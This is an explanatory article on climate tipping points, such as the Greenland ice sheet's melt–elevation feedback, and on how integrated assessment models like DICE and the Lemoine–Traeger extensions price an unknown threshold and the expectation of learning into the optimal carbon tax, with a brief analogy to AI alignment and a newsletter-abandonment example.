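# Learning about climate tipping thresholds and the case for earlier precaution

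## Climate tipping points and the models used to price them

A climate tipping point is a level of warming past which some part of the climate system shifts into a different state and does not shift back when temperatures fall again. Ice sheets, ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest may all have one. Nobody knows exactly where these levels lie, and economists disagree about how that uncertainty should affect the pace of emissions cuts. One view is that the prospect of better knowledge is itself a reason to cut sooner, because a planner who expects to learn later where the danger starts should keep open the option of stopping short of it. The opposite view is that if better knowledge is coming, it is better to wait for it and spend the money then. A similar question may arise for artificial intelligence if making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend becomes suddenly harder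 past some level of capability.

### The Greenland ice sheet

The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the global sea level by 7.42 metres. It is up to about three kilometres thick, so much of its surface is high up in cold air. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air. *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (Petrini, Scherrenberg and colleagues, 2025) and *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) both assume that air cools by 6 °C per kilometre of height. At that rate, a surface that has sunk by 200 metres is in air 1.2 °C warmer, even if the global climate has not changed. The warmer air melts more ice, and the surface sinks further. Glaciologists call this the melt–elevation feedback.

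As melting thins the ice sheet and lowers its surface, the land beneath carries less weight and rises over centuries or millennia, lifting the surface back towards colder air. In simulations by Petrini and colleagues, the ice sheet tipped when the lowering from melt outweighed this uplift. About half the ice survived with the climate held at 3.2 °C of global warming, but almost none did at 3.4 °C.

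"Abrupt" therefore describes how the final outcome depends on warming more than how quickly that outcome arrives. Even in the hottest scenario that Bochow and colleagues tried, with Greenland's summers 7 °C warmer than today's, the ice sheet could take up to 5,000 years to disappear.

*Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz, 2026) tested whether the ice sheet would regrow if the world cooled. Its ten simulations started with different amounts of ice, from none to the full pre-industrial volume, and kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. The runs ended in four different states: the full ice sheet, and smaller ones with about 50%, 30% and 20% of its volume. In the model, then, the climate alone does not determine the ice sheet's size. Once the volume drops below a critical level, between 70% and 83% of the pre-industrial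 figure, at least half of today's ice stays lost even if CO2 and temperature return to pre-industrial levels. The main obstacle to regrowth is that the remaining surface is too low and too warm. The team has yet to work out which global temperatures would trigger these shifts, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet*.

Bochow and colleagues found that, because ice responds slowly, the world could pass the critical temperature and still save most of the ice sheet if warming fell below 1.5 °C again within a few centuries. In one of their two ice-sheet models, the ice always grew back after a long overshoot to the size that the final temperature would support. In the other, it could fail to do so at temperatures up to about half a degree below the threshold. Petrini and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a gradual, almost linear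 decline rather than a sharp threshold. Estimates of the critical warming are correspondingly wide, and *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) uses a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C.

A tipping threshold is the level of warming (or of CO2) past which part of the climate system changes abruptly and no policy can reverse the change on timescales that matter to policymakers. Other parts of the system also have feedbacks. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) lists fire and tree growth in the Amazon and salt transport by the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

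### What DICE does

Cutting emissions costs money now, but most of the harm it prevents would fall decades or centuries later. Economists weigh the two using integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate and compute the emissions path with the highest total welfare. The most widely used is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first built around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its latest version.

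DICE is a loop. Labour and capital produce output, and output produces emissions. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet, and warming destroys a share of output. What is left in each five-year period is

net output = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × gross output,

where Ω is the share lost to climate damage and Λ the share spent on abatement, meaning cuts in emissions below what they would otherwise be. A single imagined decision-maker, the planner, runs this world economy. In each period the planner decides how much of net output people consume, how much goes into new capital, and what fraction μ of emissions to abate. The aim is to maximise the well-being that people get from consumption, added up over everyone and over several centuries, with later years counting for less and extra consumption counting for less the richer people are.

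Barrage and Nordhaus estimate damage at 3.1% of output for 3 °C of warming and 7.0% for 4.5 °C. Eliminating emissions entirely would have cost 11% of output in 2020 but would cost only 2.7% in 2100, because clean technology gets cheaper and the economy uses less carbon for each dollar it produces. This falling cost is a reason to make some of the emissions cuts later.

A tonne of CO2 emitted today causes a little damage in every later year, and the present value of that damage is the social cost of carbon. Abating a tonne is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Each further cut costs more than the one before, so the planner abates until the cost of the last tonne equals the social cost of carbon. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes the cost of abatement as θ₁μ^θ₂ times gross output, where μ is the share of emissions abated. The tonnes avoided are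 σμ times gross output, where σ is emissions per unit of output. The cost of the last tonne is the ratio of the two derivatives with respect to μ, θ₁θ₂μ^(θ₂−1)/σ. A tax equal to this cost at the planner's chosen level of abatement would lead firms to make every cut cheaper than the tax and no others, which is why economists call it the optimal carbon tax. One can calculate a social cost of carbon for any emissions path, but it equals the optimal tax only on the optimal path.

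### Why nothing tips in DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus represent tipping points as a loss that rises smoothly with warming, which removes the threshold that makes them distinctive. Drawing on a study of the economic cost of tipping points, they add a loss of 1% of output at 3 °C of warming and scale it with the square of the temperature. The loss is therefore about 0.4% at 2 °C and 0.25% at 1.5 °C, and each tenth of a degree adds only slightly more than the one before. They write that the quadratic form does not reflect concerns about threshold damages. The size of any such loss is also uncertain. In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) describe their estimates of the economic cost of tipping points as "probable underestimates", partly because the estimates leave out some tipping points and some of the links between them.

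The smooth damage curve in DICE is also reversible. Damage depends on the temperature in that year, so if the planet cools, damage falls back along the same curve. An ice sheet with four equilibrium states does not recover along the same path when temperatures fall.

Finally, Nordhaus's equations are deterministic, so the planner knows every parameter and the whole future in advance. The 2023 version adjusts the discount rate for uncertain growth, but the planner still never receives new information or makes a decision that depends on it. To study learning, a modeller must first add something that the planner does not know.

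### Choosing before the facts are in

Running DICE many times with different values of an unknown quantity and averaging the results does not capture the planner's ignorance. As Lemoine and Rudik (2017) explain in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, the modeller is uncertain which run is the true one, but the planner in each run knows that value from the start.

In a hypothetical example, the threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet is either 1.5 °C or 2.5 °C, with even odds, and a planner who knew which would let warming rise to just below it. Model runs for the two cases would peak at about 1.5 °C and 2.5 °C, for an average of about 2 °C. No sensible planner who didn't know the threshold would choose that peak. The ice sheet would be lost if the threshold were 1.5 °C, but if it were 2.5 °C, the planner would have paid for half a degree of abatement that was not needed to protect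 the ice sheet.

Dynamic programming deals with this by making the planner choose under the same ignorance that the real world faces. The planner judges each possible choice today by two things added together: its immediate payoff, and the expected value of the situation it leaves for tomorrow. Written out as what mathematicians call a Bellman equation,

value of today's situation = the highest available [payoff today + β × expected value of tomorrow's situation],

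where β, a number slightly below one, discounts the future. Tomorrow's situation has a value because tomorrow's planner will also choose well, under the same rule, and so on into the future. In practice modellers often start from a distant final period and work backwards, and the result is a rule giving the best action in any situation that might come about. A fixed schedule drawn up in advance could not respond to events.

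The planner's situation includes beliefs as well as the temperature and the stock of capital. In a threshold model, the planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over where the threshold lies, and revises it as evidence comes in. Because tomorrow's situation includes tomorrow's beliefs, the planner can take into account today that those beliefs will be better, without knowing what they will be. Computing time grows steeply with every quantity the planner has to track, which is one reason such models often represent the climate more crudely than DICE does.

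### Risk, learning and the expectation of learning

If a model includes both an unknown threshold and a planner who can learn, its carbon tax will differ from the one in DICE for several reasons at once. People who discuss such results often conflate three questions.

The risk of tipping raises the carbon tax because each extra tonne emitted slightly increases the chance of an irreversible loss. A planner will pay to reduce that chance even if nobody ever learns more about the threshold. This effect can be measured by comparing the tax in a model with a threshold to the tax in one without, with learning switched off in both.

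A planner can learn about tipping thresholds as the world warms, whether or not policy changes. If the world reaches a new temperature and nothing tips, the threshold is probably higher. This inference is called learning by safe passage. Research and monitoring can also provide information before the world reaches a new temperature. Both kinds of learning assume that there is something fixed to discover. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, distinguishes an unknown parameter, which has one true value throughout, from a risk, whose outcome is decided anew by chance in each period. Observation can narrow down a parameter, but if tipping is pure chance with known odds, a decade without tipping gives no information about whether the next will be safe.

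The anticipation effect is the change in today's best policy caused solely by the expectation of learning later. Suppose two planners have the same prior, economy and damages, but one expects research to locate the threshold in, say, 2050, and the other expects to stay ignorant. Because they know the same things today, any difference between their taxes today must come from that expectation.

No other comparison isolates the effect of anticipating learning. Comparing a learning model with standard DICE mixes this effect with the effect of tipping risk. Comparing the tax before and after good news arrives measures the planner's response to the news. Comparing a planner who already knows the threshold with one who doesn't mixes differences in what they know with differences in what they expect.

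Lemoine and Rudik carried out the right comparison, though for a different unknown. Their uncertain quantity is climate sensitivity, roughly how much warming a given rise in CO2 eventually brings, which is a smooth parameter with no threshold in it. They solved one DICE-based model three times and calculated the optimal tax per tonne of CO2:

| Run | Tax in 2005 | Tax fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
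| No uncertainty | $7.80 | $23.25 |
| Uncertainty, no learning | $7.87 | $23.46 |
| Uncertainty, learning expected | $8.52 | $24.57 |

Uncertainty alone adds seven cents in 2005, and expecting to learn adds another 65 cents, or about 8%. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would give the combined 72 cents without separating the two effects. The last column is harder to interpret because by then the learning planner has observed fifty years of temperatures, so the gap also reflects what that planner knows that the planner who does not learn doesn't.

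The tax rises in their model for two main reasons. Bad news about sensitivity tends to coincide with high temperatures, and a cooler planet leaves more room to respond to whatever is learned. Higher emissions also give a clearer signal and so speed up learning, which lowers the tax, but this effect is smaller in their calculations.

Other models have given different results. Lemoine and Rudik report that anticipated learning greatly weakened the effect of uncertainty on emissions policy in one study, weakened it slightly in another, and made almost no difference in a third. They could not determine why the results differ because the papers use different settings and solution methods. The direction of the effect is also ambiguous in theory. Future information makes flexibility valuable, but warming and abatement spending are both hard to reverse, and which of them limits the planner's later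 choices more depends on the case.

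## How an unknown threshold raises the optimal carbon tax

In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger (2012) added a temperature threshold at an unknown level to the 2007 version of DICE and computed the optimal carbon tax with and without it. In their central case, the threshold raised the 2015 tax by up to about 40%. *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published version, reports that the effect on the tax grows over time and that peak warming falls by up to 0.5 °C.

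### Before and after tipping

The model uses the standard DICE climate equations until the world crosses the threshold, after which one parameter in them changes permanently.

Lemoine and Traeger modeled two such changes. In one, the feedbacks that amplify warming get stronger, for instance because thawing permafrost releases methane, and climate sensitivity jumps from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C per doubling of CO2. In the other, oceans, soils and forests take up less carbon, and the flow of CO2 out of the atmosphere drops by 25%, 50% or 75%. Each run contains one possible tipping point. The planner knows what effect it would have and is uncertain only about the temperature that triggers it. The change takes effect immediately, an assumption that later models drop.

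To decide how hard to avoid tipping, the planner needs to know how bad the world would be afterwards, so the calculation starts there. Once the threshold is behind the planner, its location no longer matters, and what remains is an ordinary DICE problem with one altered parameter. Solving it gives V₁, the highest welfare the planner can still reach after tipping from any combination of capital, CO2, temperature and date. The value of a world that has not tipped, V₀, then follows from

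V₀ today = the highest available [welfare this year + β × ((1 − h) × V₀ next year + h × V₁ next year)],

where h is the hazard, the probability that the world tips between this year and the next. V₀ appears on both sides, so the computer starts from a guess and recalculates until the answer stops changing.

Several earlier models of climate catastrophe fixed the loss in advance. In this model, the loss is the gap between V₀ and V₁ at the moment of tipping, so it depends on what the planner did before and can do afterwards. If feedbacks strengthen while atmospheric CO2 is still low, the planner can cut emissions sharply and limit the extra warming. If they strengthen when CO2 is already high, even very deep cuts can't bring the stock down quickly, so the loss is larger.

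The losses are severe but far from ruinous. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, calculates that the three feedback changes raise damage by 80%, 180% and 300%. Damage in this version of DICE is about 2.5% of output at 3 °C, so the largest change would raise it to about 9% once temperatures had fully adjusted to the same amount of CO2. In Wiskich's own model, by contrast, damage rises more than thirtyfold.

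### How likely the next tenth of a degree is to tip the climate

Under the planner's uniform prior, the threshold is equally likely to be any temperature between the highest the world has already reached and 4.27 °C. Lemoine and Traeger chose this upper bound so that the average threshold, seen from 2005 when the model world was 0.73 °C warmer than in 1900, would be 2.5 °C. Without any tipping point, warming in their model peaks at 3.33 °C. About 27% of the 2005 prior lies above that peak, which is in effect the chance that no threshold is within reach.

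While the world is warming, the hazard is

h = (T_next − T) / (T_max − T),

where T is this year's temperature, T_next is next year's and T_max is the upper bound. The numerator is the stretch of new temperatures that the world is about to enter, and the denominator is the whole stretch where the threshold could still be. If the temperature holds steady or falls, the hazard is zero. The formula uses the underlying trend, so an unusually hot year cannot tip the climate by itself.

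Suppose the world is at 1.4 °C and warms by another 0.1 °C. The threshold could be anywhere in the remaining 2.87 °C, so the hazard is 0.1 / 2.87, or about 3.5%. At 3.0 °C only 1.27 °C remains, so the hazard from another 0.1 °C is 0.1 / 1.27, or about 7.9%. By reaching 3.0 °C safely, the planner has ruled out every lower threshold, so the probability once assigned to those temperatures has shifted to the ones still ahead.

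### Two new terms in the price of a tonne

The optimal tax equals the harm that one more tonne does. A threshold changes that harm, and differentiating the equation for V₀ shows how.

The expected value of next year's world is (1 − h)V₀ + hV₁. One more tonne emitted this year changes it in three places. Let D₀ be the resulting fall in V₀, D₁ the fall in V₁, and m the rise in the hazard. The total loss is

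(1 − h)D₀ + hD₁ + m(V₀ − V₁),

and collecting the terms in D₀ gives

D₀ + h(D₁ − D₀) + m(V₀ − V₁).

The optimal tax is this sum, discounted by β and converted from welfare into dollars.

Without tipping points, h and m are both zero and only D₀ is left. Lemoine and Traeger call the term h(D₁ − D₀) the differential welfare impact. A tonne of CO2 usually does more harm after tipping than before, because the altered climate warms more for the same amount of CO2 or because CO2 stays in the atmosphere longer. The planner weights that extra harm by the chance of tipping.

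The term m(V₀ − V₁) is the marginal hazard effect. The extra tonne makes tipping slightly more likely, and tipping lowers the value by V₀ − V₁. With a uniform prior, m is the warming the tonne causes by next year, divided by T_max − T. The same small amount of warming therefore adds more than twice as much hazard at 3.0 °C as at 1.4 °C.

Both terms are small in any single year. If the world warms by 0.02 °C in a year from 1.4 °C, the hazard is about 0.7%. Even if a tonne did twice as much harm after tipping as before, the differential welfare impact would add only 0.7% to D₀. The marginal hazard effect is a large loss multiplied by a tiny change in probability, because temperature responds slowly to emissions. With the model's parameters, an extra watt per square metre of heating warms the surface by about 0.03 °C in the first year and by about 0.8 °C eventually.

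### Where most of the increase comes from

Lemoine and Traeger appear to give two explanations for the higher tax. In the conclusion of their 2012 paper, they write that tipping points act primarily through the marginal hazard effect, because the yearly chance of crossing a threshold is small. In the appendix, they split the tax into components and find that the largest part of the increase comes from the way current emissions interact with future threshold crossings. The marginal hazard effect is second, and the differential welfare impact is too small to plot.

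The two statements are compatible because the marginal hazard effect, as they define it, covers only a crossing within the coming year. D₀ already includes every later crossing. V₀ is the value of a world that has not tipped yet but still might, so the harm a tonne does to V₀ includes the warming it causes in 2040 or 2090 and the extra hazard in those years. D₀ is therefore larger than its counterpart in standard DICE. The conclusion compares the two one-year terms with each other, while the appendix compares both with everything that comes later. The later years dominate, as expected, because a tonne causes most of its warming after the first year.

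In those later years, the planner mainly gains a lower chance of tipping, according to Lemoine and Traeger (2014). Summarising their published article in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, they write that tipping points primarily raise the tax "in order to make future tipping points less likely". Wiskich summarises the same article as finding a 25% to 40% increase in the near-term tax, with only a small component due to the hazard's dependence on policy. The two summaries are consistent if that small component is the one-year marginal hazard effect. If it is meant to cover all years, they conflict, and Lemoine and Traeger are better placed to know what their article found.

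A different model gives a similar result. In an analysis published on VoxEU, a possible drop in productivity brings the carbon price to $71 per tonne of CO2. About $6 of that reflects ordinary marginal damage, $14 reflects what the article calls raising the stakes, and the largest part, $52, reflects averting the risk.

### The tax and the temperature

The table gives Lemoine and Traeger's results for the strongest version of each tipping point. The paths assume that the world happens not to cross the threshold, so they show how a planner behaves under the threat of tipping.

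| Possible tipping point | Optimal tax in 2015, per tonne of CO2 | Peak warming | Peak CO2, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about $10 | 3.3 °C | 637 |
| Stronger feedbacks (climate sensitivity rises to 6 °C) | $13.50 | 2.8 °C | 560 |
| Weaker carbon sinks (75% less CO2 leaves the air) | $14 | 3.0 °C | 588 |

The weakest versions lower the peak only to 3.0 °C for feedbacks and 3.2 °C for sinks.

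The risk of weaker carbon sinks raises the optimal tax slightly more in 2015, but the risk of stronger feedbacks lowers peak warming more under the optimal policy. The sink risk matters earlier because, once sinks weaken, carbon can flow back out of the land and oceans for a while whatever the planner does, so tipping does considerable damage even when CO2 is still low. The damage from stronger feedbacks grows as CO2 accumulates, and so does their effect on the tax. As a share of the tax without tipping, the increase peaks shortly after 2050 for sinks and shortly after 2100 for feedbacks.

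Lemoine and Traeger write that the possibility of tipping has "only a modest effect on near-term abatement". This is because, under their cost parameters, each further cut costs more than the last, so abatement rises by a smaller percentage than the tax. In 2015, raising the tax by 40%, from $10 to $14 a tonne, would increase the planner's abatement from about 15% of emissions to about 18%. Cumulative abatement can still change a great deal, because the proportional increase in the tax is bigger later in the century, when cutting emissions is also cheaper. In this model, then, the threat of an unknown threshold is a stronger argument for a steep rise in the tax than for very deep cuts straight away.

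The planner lowers the chance of tipping but still accepts a large risk, because losses in the model are moderate and early abatement is expensive. Under the base prior, and counting from 2005, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 73% on a path that peaks at 3.3 °C and about 58% on one that peaks at 2.8 °C.

A planner who knew the threshold would act differently. Using an earlier version of the model, Lemoine and Traeger found in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2011) that a planner would keep warming below a threshold known to be 2.5 °C or higher.

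The dollar amounts are less reliable than the percentages. When Lemoine and Traeger let the planner reset policy every year, instead of every ten years as in the original DICE, the 2015 social cost of carbon fell by about $4 with no tipping point in either case. That is as much as the strongest tipping point changed it. Comparing runs of the same model avoids this problem, but the size of the increase still depends on the model version. In the 2011 version, which has no separate temperature variable and so handles the warming delay more crudely, the near-term social cost of carbon rose by up to 50%. Weaker carbon sinks were the least important of four tipping points in that version, but they had the largest effect on the 2015 tax in the 2012 version.

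### How much depends on the prior

Climate science offers little guidance on the threshold's upper bound of 4.27 °C, so Lemoine and Traeger varied it between 3 °C and 9 °C and found that lowering it changes policy more than raising it does. With the bound at 3 °C, a tenth of a degree of warming from 1.4 °C has a 6.3% chance of crossing the threshold. The tax in 2015 reaches $16.50 for the strong tipping points, and warming peaks just above 2.5 °C. With the bound at 9 °C, the chance falls to 1.3%, and policy moves back towards the path without a tipping point.

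A diffuse prior therefore weakens the case for precaution in this model. The more widely the planner spreads the possible thresholds, the less likely it is that a given step of warming will cross one. The effect of extra uncertainty here depends on which thresholds it makes more probable, although people sometimes argue that knowing less about a danger should make policy more cautious. Raising the upper bound puts more probability on thresholds that the world would never reach.

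Lemoine and Traeger themselves call threshold distributions "guesstimates", and they also tested a planner who dislikes relying on guesses. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet with known odds to one with the same average odds but less evidence behind them. In the model, the year-to-year variation in temperature is an ordinary risk, which a long record makes measurable, and the hazard of tipping is ambiguous. The planner no longer values next year's world at the plain average of V₀ and V₁ but at

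f⁻¹[(1 − h)f(V₀) + h f(V₁)],

where f is a function that flattens out as welfare rises. This gives a number below the average, and it falls further below as f becomes more curved.

Ambiguity aversion could in principle raise or lower the tax. It makes the planner more willing to pay to avoid tipping when the hazard is small, but when tipping is already likely and costly to prevent, an ambiguity-averse planner may prefer to save the money for the world after tipping. The yearly hazard in the climate model is small, so the tax rises, but not by much. Lemoine and Traeger raised their measure of aversion from 2, which is neutral, to an extreme value of 100. This increased the optimal tax in 2015 by about 6% for the medium-strength version of either tipping point, and the optimal tax in 2050 by 12% for feedbacks and 7% for sinks. Lemoine and Traeger (2016) later published this part of the work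 separately in *Ambiguous tipping points* and again found that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal tax.

Lowering the upper bound on the threshold from 4.27 °C to 3 °C raises the optimal tax by about 20%, several times the effect of extreme ambiguity aversion. In this model, evidence about where the threshold lies therefore matters more to the tax than the planner's attitude to ambiguity.

### Learning is present in every run with a threshold

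Every planner in the 2012 model who faces a threshold also learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it without tipping. Lemoine and Traeger compare these planners with one in a world without tipping, where there is nothing to learn. The 35% to 40% increase in the 2015 tax therefore combines the risk of tipping with any effect of expecting to learn, so it is not evidence that learning raises the tax.

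Separating the two would require a run with a planner who never updates, like the middle row of Lemoine and Rudik's table. Wiskich makes a similar comparison in a different model, with a uniform prior running up to 6 °C. One planner knows at once whether the world has tipped, and the other never finds out. Learning that tipping has not occurred lowers the tax, because the informed planner can rule out that the damage is already under way, while the other must allow for it. If temperature rises linearly, the tax as a share of output grows about half as fast with learning as without it. The comparison therefore mostly measures how policy responds to good news and does not isolate the anticipation effect.

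### Three thresholds at once

The climate may have several thresholds, and crossing one could bring others closer. In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger combined stronger feedbacks and weaker sinks with a third change, after which damage rises with the cube of temperature instead of the square. The third change represents events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which would make each further degree harder to adapt to. Each threshold may or may not have been crossed, so there are eight possible worlds, each with its own problem to solve. The problems are again solved backwards, starting from the world in which all three thresholds have been crossed.

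They also removed an allowance for catastrophes that Nordhaus had included in the smooth damage curve, since the model now represented such events directly. The allowance had made up about half of DICE's damage at 1 °C of warming. Without it, the optimal tax in 2015 with no tipping points is $5.70 per tonne of CO2 instead of about $10. The 2012 model had kept the standard damage curve, so it added tipping points to a curve that already included some catastrophe damage.

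The upper bound for each threshold is now 7.8 °C, chosen so that the planner in 2005 expects to cross the first of the three at 2.5 °C. Warming from 1.4 °C to 1.5 °C has a 1.6% chance of crossing any particular threshold and about a 4.6% chance of crossing at least one.

| Possible tipping points | Increase in the 2015 tax, per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Damage rises faster with temperature | $2.40 |
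| Stronger feedbacks (climate sensitivity rises to 5 °C) | $1.50 |
| Weaker carbon sinks (CO2 leaves the air at half the rate) | $1.10 |
| All three together | about $5.30 |

All three together roughly double the 2015 tax, to $11, and raise the 2050 tax from $15.30 to $29.70. Peak warming drops from almost 4 °C to just under 3 °C.

The combined increase exceeds the sum of the separate ones by about 5% in 2015, and the excess grows to 30% by 2050. Tipping one element can make another more likely or more harmful, especially when feedbacks strengthen and damage steepens together. But each tonne not emitted lowers the chance of all three at once, so a tax that guards against one threshold already partly guards against the others. Lemoine and Traeger conclude that adding up results for single tipping points gives a reasonable first approximation. This supports using simpler models for today's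 tax, but less so for taxes later in the century.

They also calculated that following a moderate climate policy until 2050 before adopting the optimal one would cost $1.9 trillion, provided that the planner switches immediately if a tipping point is crossed earlier. If the planner switches only after the second tipping point, the loss is $3.9 trillion. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), reports that the three tipping points increase the cost of delaying optimal policy until mid-century by nearly 150%. If no tipping point is crossed in the meantime, a delay of up to fifty years hardly changes the optimal tax when the planner acts. The cost of waiting comes from the additional warming during the delay and the chance that it crosses a threshold.

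## What warming without tipping teaches, and what delay hides

A planner can learn from safe passage without research on ice sheets or ocean currents, by ruling out a threshold at any temperature the world has already reached without tipping. This assumes, as most economists who study unknown thresholds do, that the planner notices a crossing as soon as it happens.

### What each safe step rules out

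Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 °C and 4.0 °C, and the world warms from 1.5 °C in steps of half a degree. The first step covers 0.5 °C of that 2.5 °C range, so it has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. If nothing tips, 2.0 °C of the range remains, and the next step has a 25% chance. If nothing tips again, the third step, from 2.5 °C to 3.0 °C, has a 33% chance.

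The chance of getting through all three steps is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67, or 40%, so the chance of tipping by 3.0 °C is 60%. A single step from 1.5 °C to 3.0 °C also carries a 60% risk, because it covers 1.5 °C of the 2.5 °C range. With fifteen steps of 0.1 °C, the hazard per step is lower, rising from 4% to 9%, but there are more steps, so the total is still 60%.

Warming in small steps can help by postponing a crossing and leaving time for research to locate the threshold by other means. It also lets a planner who notices a crossing at once stop close to the threshold instead of far beyond it. But the pace of warming does not change the chance that the threshold lies between 1.5 °C and 3.0 °C.

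### Whether survival is reassuring

The rising hazards in this example come from the uniform prior. The table compares it with two other priors that give the first step the same 20% chance of tipping. The second column shows the probability that the threshold lies more than x degrees above 1.5 °C.

| Prior | Threshold more than x °C above 1.5 °C | 1.5 to 2.0 °C | 2.0 to 2.5 °C | 2.5 to 3.0 °C | Total by 3.0 °C |
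|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to 4.0 °C | 1 − x/2.5 | 20% | 25% | 33% | 60% |
| Exponential | 0.8^(2x) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| Fat-tailed | 2/(2 + x) | 20% | 17% | 14% | 43% |

Under all three priors, a safe step raises the planner's estimate of where the threshold lies, but the priors differ in how much further the world can expect to warm before reaching it. With the uniform prior, the median distance to the threshold shrinks from 1.25 °C at the start to 0.5 °C once the world has reached 3.0 °C, because the world is approaching the fixed upper end of the range. With the exponential prior, that distance stays at about 1.6 °C however far the world has warmed. With the fat-tailed prior, it grows from 2.0 °C to 3.5 °C, because each safe step makes it more plausible that the threshold is very far away.

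Reaching 3.0 °C without tipping would do little to show which prior was right, because the three priors gave that outcome similar probabilities of 40%, 51% and 57%. Whether a planner should find it reassuring therefore depends mostly on a judgement made beforehand, based on physics or convention.

Under a single prior, warming without tipping can be both good and bad news. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the part of the uniform prior above 3.33 °C amounts to the chance that no threshold is within reach. As the world warms from 1.4 °C to 2.5 °C without tipping, that chance rises from 33% to 53%, but the hazard from another tenth of a degree also rises, from 3.5% to 5.6%. The planner becomes more confident that there is no threshold to cross, but also more worried about the next step, because the remaining danger lies in a narrower range.

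### Why policy sticks at the highest safe temperature

A planner who learns that a temperature is safe by reaching it without tipping runs a risk of tipping only when the temperature exceeds its previous maximum. The harm from an extra tonne of CO2 therefore jumps once emissions exceed the level that holds the temperature steady.

In a hypothetical example, holding the temperature steady means abating every tonne that costs up to $40. Emitting one more tonne would do $65 of harm, with $15 from ordinary damage and $50 from the risk of entering unexplored temperatures, so the planner spends the $40 to avoid it. Cutting one tonne further would also cost about $40 but would prevent only the $15 of ordinary damage, because the planner already knows that the current temperature is safe. The planner therefore holds the temperature steady. Years earlier, when the last tonne needed to do this cost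 $90, letting the temperature rise was the better choice. As clean technology gets cheaper, the planner keeps the temperature steady until the cost falls below $15, and then starts to cool the planet.

Lemoine and Traeger produced this pattern in a version of their model with no lag between CO2 and temperature, where the best policy kept the temperature constant over most of the following century.

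Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel had found a similar result in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), which treats the threshold as an unknown level of atmospheric pollution. In their model, the planner is content to stay at any pollution level within a certain interval. The top of the interval is the level the planner would choose if no threshold existed. At the bottom, the gain from slightly more pollution just offsets the risk of crossing the threshold.

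Suppose the interval, expressed as warming, runs from 2.0 °C to 3.3 °C. A planner who inherits a world at 1.6 °C will let it warm to 2.0 °C and stop. One who inherits 2.6 °C will stay there, because cooling the world would cost money without making it any safer. One who inherits 3.6 °C will cool the world to 3.3 °C. Planners with the same values and beliefs therefore settle permanently at different temperatures, depending on how much warming earlier governments caused without triggering a tipping point.

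The interval exists only if the threshold is fixed but unknown to the planner. Tsur and Zemel (2012) explain in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* that it disappears when random conditions trigger the event, because the hazard then remains even if the planner halts warming.

### A plan that already includes the lesson

In the same survey, Tsur and Zemel point out that each safe step into unexplored territory gives the planner information about the threshold, but no reason to revise the original plan unless the event itself interrupts it. This matters for whether expecting to learn should change policy today.

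A plan such as "warm to 2.3 °C and then stop" applies only as long as nothing has tipped. If the world reaches 2.0 °C safely, the planner learns that the threshold is above 2.0 °C, but the rest of the plan already assumed this. A planner who updates after every step will therefore act the same way as one who wrote a careful schedule in advance, provided the schedule also says what to do if the climate tips. In this setting, learning from warming without tipping has no anticipation effect of its own. Such an effect would require news that could change the plan before the threshold is crossed.

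*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) proves a stronger result for a problem unrelated to climate. A website decides how many newsletters to send each reader. More newsletters earn more, but each reader has a fixed, hidden limit and unsubscribes for good once the number exceeds it. The site's best policy is to choose one number at the start and never change it, rather than to start low and send more for as long as the reader stays.

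Suppose the best plan sends y newsletters this week and a larger number, z, next week. The proof compares this plan with sending z this week. Readers whose limit is below y leave either way. For everyone else, the plan implies that z is worth trying once the site knows that their limit is at least y. Sending z this week would therefore do at least as well.

The best number of newsletters maximises the earnings from a reader who stays, multiplied by the chance that the reader stays. If readers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 newsletters a week and earnings are proportional to the number sent, the site should send five a week from the start, even though it immediately loses half its readers. A site that started with two and worked up to five would eventually lose the same half, and what it earned from them in the meantime would not make up for sending fewer newsletters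 to the rest. The best number is the same however much weight the site gives to future earnings.

The result depends on each reader's limit being fixed. If readers drew new limits every week, the best policy would still be to send a constant number of newsletters, but for a site that values each week at 90% of the one before, that number would be about 2.4 instead of five. It would be smaller because the site would take the same risk again every week, whereas a reader with a fixed limit who has accepted five newsletters once will always accept five.

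Johari and Schmit also found that experimenting becomes worthwhile if mistakes are survivable. When readers who receive too many newsletters sometimes stay anyway, the best policy is to adjust the number until the site is confident enough, and then stop. These readers give the site a warning that it can act on. Warming without tipping gives no such warning to a planner who faces an irreversible threshold.

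The newsletter result applies only partly to the climate. A website can send five newsletters tomorrow, but the climate takes decades to warm, and the economy gains from emitting along the way as well as from the final temperature. A climate planner may therefore approach a chosen temperature gradually because of cost. But the proof shows that learning is not a reason to go gradually if the only way to learn is by warming without tipping.

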